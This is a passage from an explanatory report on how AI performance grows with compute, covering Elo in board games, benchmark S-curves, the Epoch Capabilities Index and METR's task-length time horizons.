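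They found similar patterns outside games. Each tenfold increase in compute cut the error of three-day temperature forecasts by a third of a degree Fahrenheit. It added 6.7 points on a 100-point scale of accuracy in predicting how proteins fold, though they found usable figures for only five systems. At the oil company BP, it raised the success rate of exploratory offshore drilling by 43 percentage points, after they adjusted for the easiest sites running out.

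They conclude from these cases that steady improvement takes exponentially more compute. The straight lines can't continue forever, because all three measures have limits. The three-day forecast error was 3.0 degrees in 2017, so the trend would bring it to zero after nine more tenfold increases in compute. The oil estimate looks unreliable even within the period the data cover. BP's compute grew about 200,000-fold between 1999 and 2020, which at the estimated rate would have added 228 percentage points to its success rate. The growing difficulty of finding oil, estimated at 14 points a year, would have removed 294. Both effects are far larger than the 100-point scale, which suggests that the analysis could not really separate the effect of compute from the passage of time.

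### From Elo to strength

If Elo rises by b points with each tenfold increase in compute C, playing strength is proportional to C^(b/400), because a 400-point Elo lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. Neumann and Gros (2022) use this conversion in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* and point out that researchers had sometimes missed power laws in games because they plotted Elo.

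A common rule of thumb among chess enthusiasts is that each doubling of compute adds 70 Elo. That multiplies strength by 10^(70/400), or about 1.5, so strength grows as compute to the power of 0.58. If each doubling added about 120 Elo, strength would also double and so be proportional to compute.

| Elo per doubling of compute | Elo per tenfold increase | Strength multiplied by, per doubling | Exponent | Win rate against an opponent with half the compute |
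|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 116 | 1.2 | 0.29 | 55% |
| 70 | 233 | 1.5 | 0.58 | 60% |
| 120 | 400 | 2.0 | 1.00 | 67% |
| 150 | 500 | 2.4 | 1.25 | 70% |

The slopes that Thompson and colleagues found imply that strength grows as compute to the power of 0.61 in chess and 0.62 in Go. They present their results as a departure from economic theory, which usually assumes that output grows as a power of each input, with an exponent between 0 and 1. For chess and Go, the departure comes from using Elo, which is a logarithm of strength. Measured by strength itself, their data fit the economists' assumption quite well. This explanation doesn't extend to their weather forecast results, because degrees of error are not a logarithmic measure.

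### Hex and the two-thirds rule

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) ran a much cleaner experiment using Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing tokens and try to connect opposite sides of a board. Hex has simple rules, never ends in a draw, and works on boards of any size. Jones used AlphaZero, a method in which a neural network learns by playing against itself while a search program looks ahead. Jones trained about 200 networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, with network sizes ranging from one layer of one neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons. Jones saved 2,800 snapshots during training and rated them by playing them against each other, using MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on these boards, to set the top of the rating scale.

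For each board size, Jones plotted the best rating reached with each amount of training compute. The curve starts flat, at the level of random play, then climbs in a straight line against the logarithm of compute and flattens again at perfect play. It has no sudden jumps of the kind a key insight might produce. On the straight part, Elo rises by about 500 per tenfold increase in compute, which means that strength grows as compute to the power of 1.25, slightly faster than compute itself.

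Jones summarises this as a rule that an agent with twice its opponent's compute wins about two thirds of the time. As Neumann and Gros note, a two-thirds win rate corresponds to an exponent of exactly 1, whereas the fitted slope implies about 70%. Jones compares the rule to a lottery in which each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and the highest number wins. If one player draws 20 numbers and the other 10, each of the 30 is equally likely to be the highest, so the first player wins two thirds of the time. Perhaps Hex players have something like a pool of strategies that grows with compute, though Jones says the resemblance could be a coincidence.

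The lottery applies to much more than board games. *When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang et al., 2026) proves that making independent attempts at a task and keeping the best one gains exactly 400 Elo for every tenfold increase in attempts, for any continuous distribution of scores. Repeated guessing, without learning between attempts, is therefore enough to make strength proportional to compute. Forethought treats logarithmic returns as a sign of brute force, and here brute force gives returns that are logarithmic in Elo and linear in strength. The method needs a reliable way to tell which attempt is best, which a chess program choosing between moves doesn't have.

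We can also measure ability in Hex by the largest board an agent has mastered. Adding one row and one column to the board multiplies the compute needed for perfect play by seven, so ability on this scale grows logarithmically with compute, even though strength on any given board grows faster than compute.

### Training against search

Jones also varied how many positions the trained agents searched before each move, from one to 512. On the 9×9 board, an agent with ten times the training compute needed about a fifteenth of the search compute to reach the same rating. This trade-off held until the search was down to a single position.

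This trade-off surprised Jones, who had thought of search as using much less compute than training and had not expected one to replace the other so easily. On reflection, Jones reasoned that a search only has to improve the choice in one position, whereas training has to improve choices across all the positions that might come up. Whether extra training reduces total compute depends on how much the program will play. Suppose training takes a million times as much compute as the search for one move. Ten times the training adds as much compute as nine million searches and saves 14/15 of a search per move, so it reduces total compute only after about 9.6 million moves.

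Search can make a trained network much stronger. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook, estimates that search adds about 2,000 Elo to the Go program AlphaGo Zero, which makes it 100,000 times as strong as the network alone.

### Other games, mostly below proportionality

Neumann and Gros trained more than 2,000 AlphaZero agents on Connect Four and Pentago, a five-in-a-row game played on a board with rotating quarters. In both games, strength grew with training compute to the power 0.55, or 220 Elo per tenfold increase. They don't know why this exponent is less than half of Jones's, but the games differ, and Jones varied both the depth and width of the networks, while Neumann and Gros varied only the width. They also warn that better tuning could change their exponents.

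When training compute was plentiful, playing strength grew as the number of parameters to the power 0.88 in Connect Four and 0.87 in Pentago, so it was closer to proportional to memory than to compute. The networks' prediction loss on positions with known best play was a poor guide to how strength would grow.

More recently, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) extended the method to single-player games in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*. They trained agents on Starpilot, a shooting game, and Craftax, a game of survival and exploration. To calculate Elo, they gave two agents the same set of starting conditions and counted the higher score in each as a win. Elo rose by 241 and 224 points per tenfold increase in compute. It was much easier to extrapolate than the games' own scores, which jump when an agent discovers a new source of points. Even so, when they trained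 with 100 times the largest compute budget used in the fit, both agents finished about 80 Elo below the prediction, missing roughly a sixth of the expected gain.

Another way to smooth out uneven scores, besides Elo, is "intrinsic performance", which *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (Hilton, Tang and Schulman, 2023) proposed. Zheng and colleagues describe it as the least training compute needed to match an agent. It is useful for comparing ways to use a compute budget, but it is circular as evidence about growth. The best agent for any budget scores exactly that budget, so plotting the best agents' scores against compute gives a straight line by definition.

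Braun (2026, *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*) ran a controlled test, which the historical data lack, by keeping one trained network fixed and changing only the number of searches per move. In the upper part of a range from 200 to 1,600 searches, each doubling added about 81 Elo. In larger matches, which ranged from 100 to 100,000 searches, the gain from each tenfold increase shrank from 469 Elo to 189 and then 137.

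| Game and resource | Source | Elo per tenfold increase | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hex, training | Jones | 500 | 1.25 |
| Chess, from 100 to 1,000 searches | Braun | 469 | 1.17 |
| Independent attempts, best one kept | Liu and colleagues | 400 | 1.00 |
| Chess, deeper part of 200 to 1,600 searches | Braun | 269 | 0.67 |
| Go programs since 1990 | Thompson and colleagues | 246 | 0.62 |
| Chess programs, 1957 to 2019 | Thompson and colleagues | 242 | 0.61 |
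| Starpilot, training | Zheng and colleagues | 241 | 0.60 |
| Craftax, training | Zheng and colleagues | 224 | 0.56 |
| Connect Four and Pentago, training | Neumann and Gros | 220 | 0.55 |
| Chess, from 10,000 to 100,000 searches | Braun | 137 | 0.34 |

Strength grows faster than compute only in Hex and in the shallowest chess searches. Most of the other exponents are around 0.6, which means that ten times the compute makes a player about four times as strong. A single exponent can be misleading, because in Braun's figures the same program's strength grows faster than compute at first and slower than compute as it searches more.

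Larger networks can play worse. In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, Neumann and Gros (2024) found that in checkers and Oware, a seed-sowing game, strength rose with network size and then fell. The agents had not reached perfect play, since Oware agents trained with different settings became stronger. In both games, many lines of play lead to the same few endings, so late positions turn up unusually often in training. The largest networks became better at judging late positions and worse at judging early ones, which matter more.

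### Perfect play and draws

In a game with a perfect strategy, improvement stops once a player plays perfectly. Random and perfect play on a 9×9 Hex board are about 2,000 Elo apart, so at Jones's slope, going from one to the other takes about 10,000 times the compute. The Connect Four agents also reached their ceiling. The strongest came within 10 Elo of a program that plays perfectly, and larger networks did no better. The game sets these limits, so a player that reaches one could still have much to learn about a harder game.

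Draws cause a similar flattening in chess, though the game is far from solved. Elo counts a draw as half a win. Suppose a program with twice the compute wins two thirds of the games that don't end in a draw. If there are no draws, its lead is 120 Elo and the exponent is 1. If 80% of games are draws, it scores only 53% overall, so its lead shrinks to 23 Elo and the exponent to 0.19, even though it still wins two thirds of the other games.

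This probably explains part of the slowdown in Braun's results. Against the most evenly matched opponents, 18% of games ended in draws at 100 searches and 56% at 100,000. Braun also ran the deepest searches partly in parallel, which weakens play somewhat, but by Braun's estimate the loss is far too small to explain the change. In *Doubling of time control*, a discussion on a computer-chess forum, one tester extrapolated that at around 3,700 to 3,800 Elo the program Komodo would draw every game against itself and gain nothing from twice the thinking time. Another participant called the figure a guess. Testers now often reduce draws by starting games from deliberately lopsided openings, which makes differences in strength easier to measure and raises the measured slope.

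Measured Elo gains also depend on the choice of opponents. Stockfish's developers warn that the Elo difference between two players depends on the conditions of the match, and *benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* says that testing new versions of Stockfish against old ones inflates the gains. Jones worried that Elo assumes players can be put in a single order, which fails completely in rock-paper-scissors. Rating every Hex agent against one top player instead gave a noisier curve of the same shape, but with a slope of 600 Elo. Neumann and Gros did a similar check with specially built Connect Four opponents and got almost the same exponent. The straight line in Elo therefore seems fairly secure in these games, though the exact exponent is less certain.

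### Do winning odds exaggerate?

A tiny advantage can decide a contest. Liu and colleagues mention the problem of fitting 26 circles into a square to maximize the sum of their radii, where an improvement from 2.634 to 2.635 set a record. A program that always reached 2.635 would win every contest against one that always reached 2.634, so its relative strength would be infinite even though its packing would be only 0.04% better.

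Long games have a similar effect. Suppose a player wins each round of a game with a probability of 55%, which is a lead of 35 Elo. In matches of 101 rounds, the same player would win about 84% of the time, a lead of about 290 Elo. The lead is about eight times as large, though neither player has become more skilled. If strength in single rounds grew with compute to the power 0.12, then among closely matched players, strength in the long matches would grow roughly in proportion to compute. Game length can't explain every difference between exponents, however, because Connect Four and Pentago had the same exponent even though their games averaged 25 and 17 turns.

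This objection weakens the linear description more than the logarithmic one. Longer matches make the Elo line steeper but leave it roughly straight, whereas they change the growth of strength from sharply diminishing returns to growth in proportion to compute. That is some reason to prefer Elo for describing the players, but it doesn't show that a 100-point Elo gain represents the same increase in skill for a beginner as for a champion.

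For someone entering a competition, the odds of winning may be what matters, however small the difference in skill behind them. The relevant odds depend on the opponent. Fogelson and colleagues point out that any budget smartphone can now beat the world chess champion. Someone who only wants to beat people therefore gains almost nothing from more compute, even though Elo and strength keep rising in matches between machines.

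## How do benchmark scores and capability indices grow with compute?

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, and a model's score is usually the percentage it gets right. Plotted against the logarithm of compute, scores tend to follow an S-curve: they stay near zero, climb, and then flatten, or saturate, towards 100%. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) observes that most benchmarks saturate within years or even months of release. Epoch AI therefore combines many benchmarks into a single index, which has no ceiling and rises roughly with the logarithm of training compute.

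### From loss to an S-curve

Fogelson and colleagues derive the S-curve from the scaling law for prediction loss. Suppose a correct answer takes T tokens and one wrong token spoils it. Let L be the model's reducible loss per token. If the unpredictable part of the loss is negligible, the model gives the right token a probability of e^(−L). If success on each token is independent of the others, the chance of getting all T right is

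accuracy = (e^(−L))^T = e^(−LT)

Reducible loss falls as a power of compute, L = A·C^(−α), where A is a constant, so

accuracy = e^(−T·A·C^(−α))

The table uses the DeepMind exponent, 0.154, and starts with a reducible loss of 1.

| Compute | Reducible loss L | Accuracy, 1 token | Accuracy, 10 tokens | Accuracy, 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 37% | 0.005% | about 0 |
| 10³ | 0.35 | 71% | 3% | about 0 |
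| 10⁶ | 0.12 | 89% | 30% | 0.0007% |
| 10⁹ | 0.041 | 96% | 66% | 2% |
| 10¹² | 0.014 | 99% | 87% | 24% |
| 10¹⁵ | 0.005 | 99.5% | 95% | 61% |

Each row describes one model, which gets nearly all one-token answers right but almost all long ones wrong. Making the answers ten times longer shifts the curve about 6.5 orders of magnitude to the right without changing its shape on the logarithmic axis. The shape is a Gompertz curve, which rises from zero more abruptly than it approaches 100%. Near the top, the error rate is approximately LT, so halving the errors requires halving the loss, which takes about 90 times the compute.

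The derivation explains the shape of the rise in scores much better than its speed. With this exponent, raising a score from 10% to 90% takes 8.7 orders of magnitude of compute, whatever the length of the answer. If effective compute grows twelvefold a year, this takes eight years, far longer than most benchmarks last. Some of the assumptions are clearly too pessimistic. A model that reasons step by step can correct a wrong token, and there are often many ways to phrase a right answer. Reinforcement learning also raises scores without lowering pretraining loss, as OpenAI's o1 and o3 showed. The tokens that decide an answer may also become predictable faster than ordinary text does.

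### Sudden jumps

Some abilities have seemed to appear suddenly as models grew. Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that such jumps can come from the choice of metric, and the derivation above extends their reasoning. In the column for 100-token answers, a millionfold increase in compute, from 10⁶ to 10¹², raises the chance of getting each token right from 89% to 99%, and the chance of a perfect answer from 0.0007% to 24%. On a test with 1,000 questions, the weaker model would almost certainly score zero, as would every model trained with less compute. A graph of perfect answers would therefore show a long flat line and then a sudden rise, even though the share of correct tokens improved steadily throughout.

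This shows that a jump in a score need not reflect a jump in the model, though some jumps may be real. On the derived curve, going from 1% to 37% takes 4.3 orders of magnitude of compute, which is more than two steps of the size that separated GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4. A longer answer moves the rise to higher compute but doesn't make it steeper on the logarithmic axis. If a score rises sharply over a much smaller range of compute, either the loss on the tokens relevant to the task fell unusually fast or one of the other assumptions failed. A smooth average loss doesn't rule out such a fall, since most tokens have nothing to do with the task.

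A metric that gives no partial credit may also be the right one. A program with one wrong character may not run, and an account number with one wrong digit is useless. On tasks like these, a model becomes useful late and rather quickly, even if it was improving smoothly all along. Partial credit is then better as an early sign that a model may become useful than as a measure of how useful it is now.

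Schaeffer and other colleagues returned to the subject in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2025). Ho and colleagues conclude from it that how well benchmark performance can be predicted depends on the metric. The dispute matters in practice because a forecaster who has only scores of zero cannot tell whether the next model will score 1% or 40%.

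### Fitting the curves

According to Fogelson and colleagues, Owen (2024) fitted logistic curves to scores on BIG-Bench and MMLU, two broad sets of language tasks, as a function of training compute in *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* A logistic curve is a symmetrical S with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−x)). Ho and colleagues report that Owen found performance moderately predictable from compute, and that forecasting was especially hard before a benchmark reached the steep part of its curve.

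In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) avoided the expense of training a new series of models by using existing models' benchmark scores. They converted each percentage to a logit, the natural logarithm of the odds of a right answer, so 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 2.2 and 99% becomes 4.6. A few weighted combinations of benchmarks accounted for most of the differences between models, and within some model families these combinations grew linearly with the logarithm of training compute.

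Converting scores to log-odds turns a logistic S-curve into a straight line with no ceiling. Both studies are therefore consistent with ability growing logarithmically with compute, if equal steps in log-odds are equal steps in ability. The Epoch Capabilities Index is based on much the same assumption but covers many more benchmarks.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The index borrows from item response theory, a statistical method that infers test-takers' abilities and the difficulty of questions from patterns of right and wrong answers. It was developed for education, where students may have sat different exams. Ho and colleagues treat each whole benchmark as one item, because results for individual questions are often unavailable. Their formula is

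score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability (elsewhere it means compute), D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is the benchmark's slope. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. The slope determines how quickly the score changes as C moves away from D.

A computer finds the values of the capabilities (C), difficulties (D) and slopes (a) that together best reproduce all the known scores. For example, an old benchmark might have a difficulty of 0, and both it and a newer benchmark might have a slope of 1. Model X scores 50% on the old benchmark, so its capability is 0. Model Y scores 90% on the old benchmark, so its capability is 2.2. Y scores only 10% on the new benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty is 4.4. Model Z scores 50% on the new benchmark, so its capability is also 4.4. X and Z have no benchmark in common, but they can be placed on the same scale because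 Y has scores on both.

With real data, the chains are noisier. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They required scores on at least four benchmarks per model to ensure enough overlap. The resulting formula reproduces scores well on widely used benchmarks and less well on others. For example, Claude models did better than predicted on a software benchmark and worse on one that involves images.

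The fit doesn't determine the zero or the unit of the scale. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, and so does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Epoch sets both by convention, giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. The index is therefore at best an interval scale, and these scores don't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a newer version of the calculation, which uses the same formula but gives each model a range of plausible values as well as a single score. The calculation uses only benchmark scores as data, not compute or release dates.

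### The index against compute

The fit uses no information about compute, so a straight-line relationship between the index and the logarithm of compute is an empirical finding. The evidence for it is limited. Across all models, capability rises with the logarithm of training compute, but newer models also have better algorithms, which makes compute look more effective than it is. To measure the slope without this effect, Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line, the shape they expected, within three families of Meta's Llama models. Each family had four models trained with the same method and data.

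Their average slope is 0.168 units of capability per unit of the natural logarithm of compute, or 0.39 per tenfold increase. GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were 0.84 apart in those units and are 20 points apart on the current scale, so a tenfold increase in training compute corresponds to roughly 9 points on the current scale. Individual families range from about 7 to 11 points.

In the index values that Epoch AI used in September 2026, the Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters score 115, 125 and 129. With the same training data, compute is proportional to the number of parameters, so the first increase in compute, about ninefold, brought 10 points and the second, about sixfold, brought 3.5. This is equivalent to 11 points per tenfold increase and then 5. Returns may therefore diminish even on a logarithmic axis, but the 90% range for the smallest model runs from 104 to 121,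 and a straight line fits well within the uncertainty ranges.

Even if each tenfold increase in compute adds 9 index points, the same models follow quite different curves on individual benchmarks. Epoch gives the example of two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. WeirdML, which asks models to write machine-learning code for unusual problems, has a slope of 0.08, while ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has a slope of 0.21.

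| Training compute | Index | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 130 | 23% | 4% |
| 10 | 139 | 37% | 21% |
| 100 | 148 | 55% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 157 | 72% | 92% |

The index rises logarithmically and scores on both WeirdML and ARC-AGI will eventually level off, but the odds of success follow a power law, as playing strength does in games. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the odds by about 2 on WeirdML (an exponent of 0.31) and about 6.6 on ARC-AGI (an exponent of 0.82). In chess, one number per player gives the odds against any opponent, but here the same gain in capability changes the odds by a different factor on each benchmark, so no single measure of "strength" could be plotted in place of the index.

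Ho and colleagues also estimate that better algorithms cut the training compute needed for a given capability about sixfold a year, twice the factor of three mentioned earlier. The estimate is very uncertain, ranging from no improvement to fiftyfold, mostly because the slope relating capability to compute is uncertain. If compute contributes little to capability, algorithms must have contributed more, and a dozen models from one company are not many for estimating that slope.

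### Recent scores and the acceleration of 2024

GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023, and o1 reached 143 at the end of 2024. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on its release in November 2026, five points above GPT-6 Astra.

These single numbers don't show how a model's performance varies by domain. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports initial scores for Astra of 166 overall, 170 on mathematics and 164 on software. Claude Fable 5.1 was two points behind Astra overall but three points ahead on software. Epoch refits the index as results come in, and Astra's overall score had risen to 169 by November, when Epoch also introduced its new calculation.

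The best score has not risen at a constant rate. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the change to April 2024, when growth became 90% faster. Ho and colleagues found a break in the same month, with capability growing 1.95 times as fast afterwards. That ratio fell just short of the twofold threshold they had set for declaring an acceleration, and their procedure gave a false alarm 38% of the time on simulated data with no acceleration.

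Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) ran a more demanding test, fitting eight kinds of curve to the earlier part of the record and checking how well each predicted the later part. The curves ranged from a single straight line to one that reaches infinity at a fixed date. The best predictor on the index was a pair of straight lines, one for models trained to reason at length before answering and one for models without that training. By September 2026, Epoch AI put the slopes at 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the others. If the line for reasoning models had continued, the best score in early November would have been about 168, with a 90% range of 164 to 174. Fable 5.2 scored at the very top of that range.

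Growth in training compute alone probably cannot explain the index's rise of 14 points a year. If each tenfold increase in compute adds 9 points, a fourfold annual increase would add about 5.5. The rest would have to come from better algorithms and data, reinforcement learning, and the extra inference compute that reasoning models use. Pretraining loss barely improved during those years, which also suggests that other factors contributed. The index's linear rise over time is therefore poor evidence about how ability grows with training compute.

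### What sets the distances between models?

Epoch AI considers the index linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150, and a change in the trend's slope indicates faster or slower progress. Epoch adds that other things people care about may not rise linearly with the index. For example, a five-point gain once corresponded roughly to a doubling in the length of tasks that models could complete.

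These distances, however, depend on the logistic formula, which Epoch assumed. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, the formula counts a rise from 50% to 60% as 0.41 units and a rise from 85% to 95% as 1.21, three times as much. A formula that is linear between 0% and 100% would make the two gains equal. Ho and colleagues also tried that formula, and it predicted held-out scores about as well. The data therefore give little reason to prefer either set of distances.

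The choice of curve can change how capability appears to grow with compute. In the first table of this section, scores on ten-token answers rise from 3% to 30%, 66% and 87% with successive thousandfold increases in compute. A scale based on the Gompertz curve makes those three steps equal, so capability grows with the logarithm of compute. The logistic formula makes them 2.6, 1.5 and 1.2 units, so each increase appears to add less capability than the one before.

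A wrong formula affects the broad trend less than it affects finer comparisons, such as whether one release was a bigger advance than the next. When benchmarks of every difficulty overlap, each part of the scale includes some that models are just beginning to solve and others that are nearly saturated. The formula then distorts every part of the scale in much the same way, so a steady climb still looks steady.

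Under the logistic formula, a score of 100% implies infinite capability, so Epoch's new calculation lowers it to 99.9%. Taken alone, a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI would put a model 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty, while 99% would put it 22 points above. Tim H (2026) objects to the index on these grounds in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*. A model's other results reduce the effect, but the index should not depend on this choice of cap at all.

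### Benchmarks made for the models they test

A more serious objection is that changes in the benchmarks could explain the change of pace in 2024. People design benchmarks to tell current models apart, so the tests change as the models do. If each new benchmark covers a narrower range of ability than the last, scores will rise faster on each successive benchmark, and progress can appear to accelerate even when it is steady.

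The slope in Epoch's formula is meant to prevent this. A rise from 20% to 80% counts as about 35 points on WeirdML and only 13 on the steeper ARC-AGI. But the correction works only if the slopes are right and every benchmark's curve has the same shape, apart from being shifted and stretched. Real benchmarks fit that shape only approximately. Epoch's calculation also pulls uncertain slopes towards a typical value, which would tend to make the steepest ones too shallow. If it estimated ARC-AGI's slope as 0.15 instead of 0.21, the same rise in score would count as 18 points, and progress would look 40% faster than it was.

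Part of the acceleration may come from a change in what the index measures. Benchmarks released from 2024 onwards are on average about 1.5 times as steep as older ones, and many of them test mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, which reasoning models are trained to do well. Adding these benchmarks tilts the index towards those skills and raises the scores of models that are good at them.

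Ho and colleagues left out random sets of benchmarks a hundred times, and the yearly gain stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 units in 95% of cases, compared with 0.55 when all benchmarks were included. They also compared benchmarks whose results the large AI companies publish with ones they don't. Models came out 0.12 units higher on the published benchmarks, or about three points on the present scale, a gap small enough to be chance. These results make it unlikely that a few odd benchmarks, or companies' efforts to excel at particular tests, produced the overall rise. They provide little evidence about the bend, because leaving out benchmarks at random doesn't remove the difference between old and new ones.

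Epoch AI looked for the bend in three other measures. METR's time horizon, which is based on how long tasks take people, showed a bend, as did an index Epoch built from mathematics benchmarks alone. A single straight line best described the third measure, an index built only from WeirdML.

These results fit both views. The mathematics index uses the same kind of formula and combines an older benchmark with newer, harder ones, so it could share the distortion. WeirdML is a single benchmark, and it shows no acceleration, as the objection would predict. Epoch suggests this may instead be because WeirdML allows models only five attempts and no outside tools, a setting that recent reinforcement learning has not targeted. It also notes that WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to detect an acceleration reliably.

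Epoch warns that the three measures that accelerated concentrate on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically and so reward a model for getting them right. The speed-up may not extend to work that is harder to check. Both sides therefore agree that progress sped up on some tasks and perhaps not on others, but they disagree about how much of the acceleration would remain on a fixed set of tests. Scoring each model only on benchmarks that existed before its release would be one way to find out, although many of those would be close to saturation by the time the strongest models took them.

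## What changes when ability is measured by the length of tasks?

The time horizon, a measure that METR introduced in 2025, is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a given probability, usually 50%. Hours are easier to interpret than points on Epoch's index, which have no natural meaning. The measure also has a true zero, so a four-hour horizon is twice as long as a two-hour one. Measured this way, AI progress over time looks very fast, with the horizon doubling every few months. The horizon grows much more slowly with compute, and the best available estimate is a power law with an exponent of about a half.

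### Tasks, timings and a fitted curve

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues gave models 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, picking out which of four files is a shell script, takes a person 3 seconds. Fixing a bug in the input to a molecular simulation takes 9 minutes, and rewriting a financial testing tool to run 30 times faster takes 8 hours. A computer scores every attempt.

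Kwa and colleagues timed skilled professionals on the tasks, in more than 800 attempts lasting 2,529 hours in total. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so a task that one person finished in one hour and another in four has a length of two hours. Researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks that had no human timings.

Each model then tried each task about eight times, and each attempt counted as a success or a failure. For every model, Kwa and colleagues fitted the formula

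chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's horizon and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model has a 50% chance of success. An 80% chance is odds of four to one, so the 80% horizon is h divided by 4^(1/β). If β is 0.86, a model with a two-hour horizon has an 80% horizon of 24 minutes. In the original study, the 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% ones.

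This is the same logistic curve that Epoch uses, but a task's difficulty is measured by how long it takes humans instead of by the models' own scores. Tasks that take humans longer also tended to be harder for models, and the logarithm of human time accounted for about 80% of the variation in average success between tasks.

The horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, not by how long a model can work alone. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that models are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. It also says that a thousand separate one-hour problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because many people could solve them in parallel. A long task, in METR's sense, is more like debugging a complex system in which each repair reveals a new fault.

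### How fast the horizon has grown

In the original study, the horizon was two seconds for GPT-2 (2019) and 110 minutes for o3 (April 2025). The horizon of the best models had doubled every 207 days (95% range: 166 to 240). Kwa and colleagues noticed that o3 lay above the trend line, which suggested that progress might have sped up.

In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the set to 228 tasks and found a doubling time of 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Changing the tasks accounted for some of the difference, since the old set had given 165 and 109 days for the same periods.

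Models soon began to outgrow the new set too. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, but *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that METR's confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks, so there was little evidence of where its abilities ended. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

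METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), it adds much longer and more open-ended tasks and finds that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours recently converted Anthropic's version of the capability index into task lengths and got 30 to 40 hours for the strongest models.

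The trend over several years is much more secure than any one model's horizon. Alexander Barry of METR (2026) found that if Opus 4.6 had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated horizon would have fallen from 12 hours to 9, because a few failures on easy tasks had flattened the fitted curve and raised the estimate. Leaving out tasks published online reduced the estimate to just over 7 hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the human timings and found that plausible errors could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

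It is harder to tell whether the trend has accelerated. METR combined a set of very short tasks with a set of longer ones, and success rates jump where the two sets meet, at about one minute. If the longer tasks separate strong models from weak ones more sharply, combining the sets could make steady progress look like an acceleration, as newer benchmarks may have done on Epoch's index.

*METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* reports that four shapes fit the data equally well, including one that levels off. Forecasts depend heavily on which shape is used. If the doubling time stays constant, the horizon reaches 125 years between mid-2031 and late 2033. If the doubling time keeps shrinking, as it does on a quadratic curve, the horizon could reach that length as early as mid-2028.

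### Small errors in long tasks

Akshit Sinha and colleagues described a mechanism in 2025 that helps explain why task lengths grow so much faster than test scores. Suppose all n steps of a task must succeed, like the tokens of a long benchmark answer, and each fails independently with probability e. The chance of finishing is then (1 − e)^n, and setting this to 50% gives

50% horizon = ln 0.5 / ln(1 − e)

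When e is small, this is about 0.69/e, so halving the error rate doubles the horizon. The last column of the table assumes that the error rate falls with compute as C^(−0.154), like the reducible loss in DeepMind's scaling law.

| Error per step | 50% horizon, in steps | 80% horizon, in steps | Compute needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| 1% | 69 | 22 | 3 million |
| 0.5% | 138 | 45 | 280 million |
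| 0.1% | 693 | 223 | 10 trillion |

Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.5% doubles the length of task that a model can finish, even though the gain looks trivial on a benchmark of single steps. Halving the errors still takes about 90 times the compute, so a tenfold increase in compute lengthens the tasks a model can finish by only about 43%. The error rate falls as a power law in compute, and task length rises as a power law with the same small exponent.

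If steps fail independently, the 80% horizon should be about 3.1 times shorter than the 50% horizon, whatever the error rate. Kwa and colleagues found a ratio of four to six, so success falls more gradually with length than the formula implies. This comparison is not conclusive, because Barry found that other reasonable curves could double some 80% horizons.

The way one model's successes and failures cluster provides better evidence. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. If each attempt were a coin toss, six attempts would all succeed on only one task in 64. Tasks of similar length must therefore differ greatly in how hard they are for the model.

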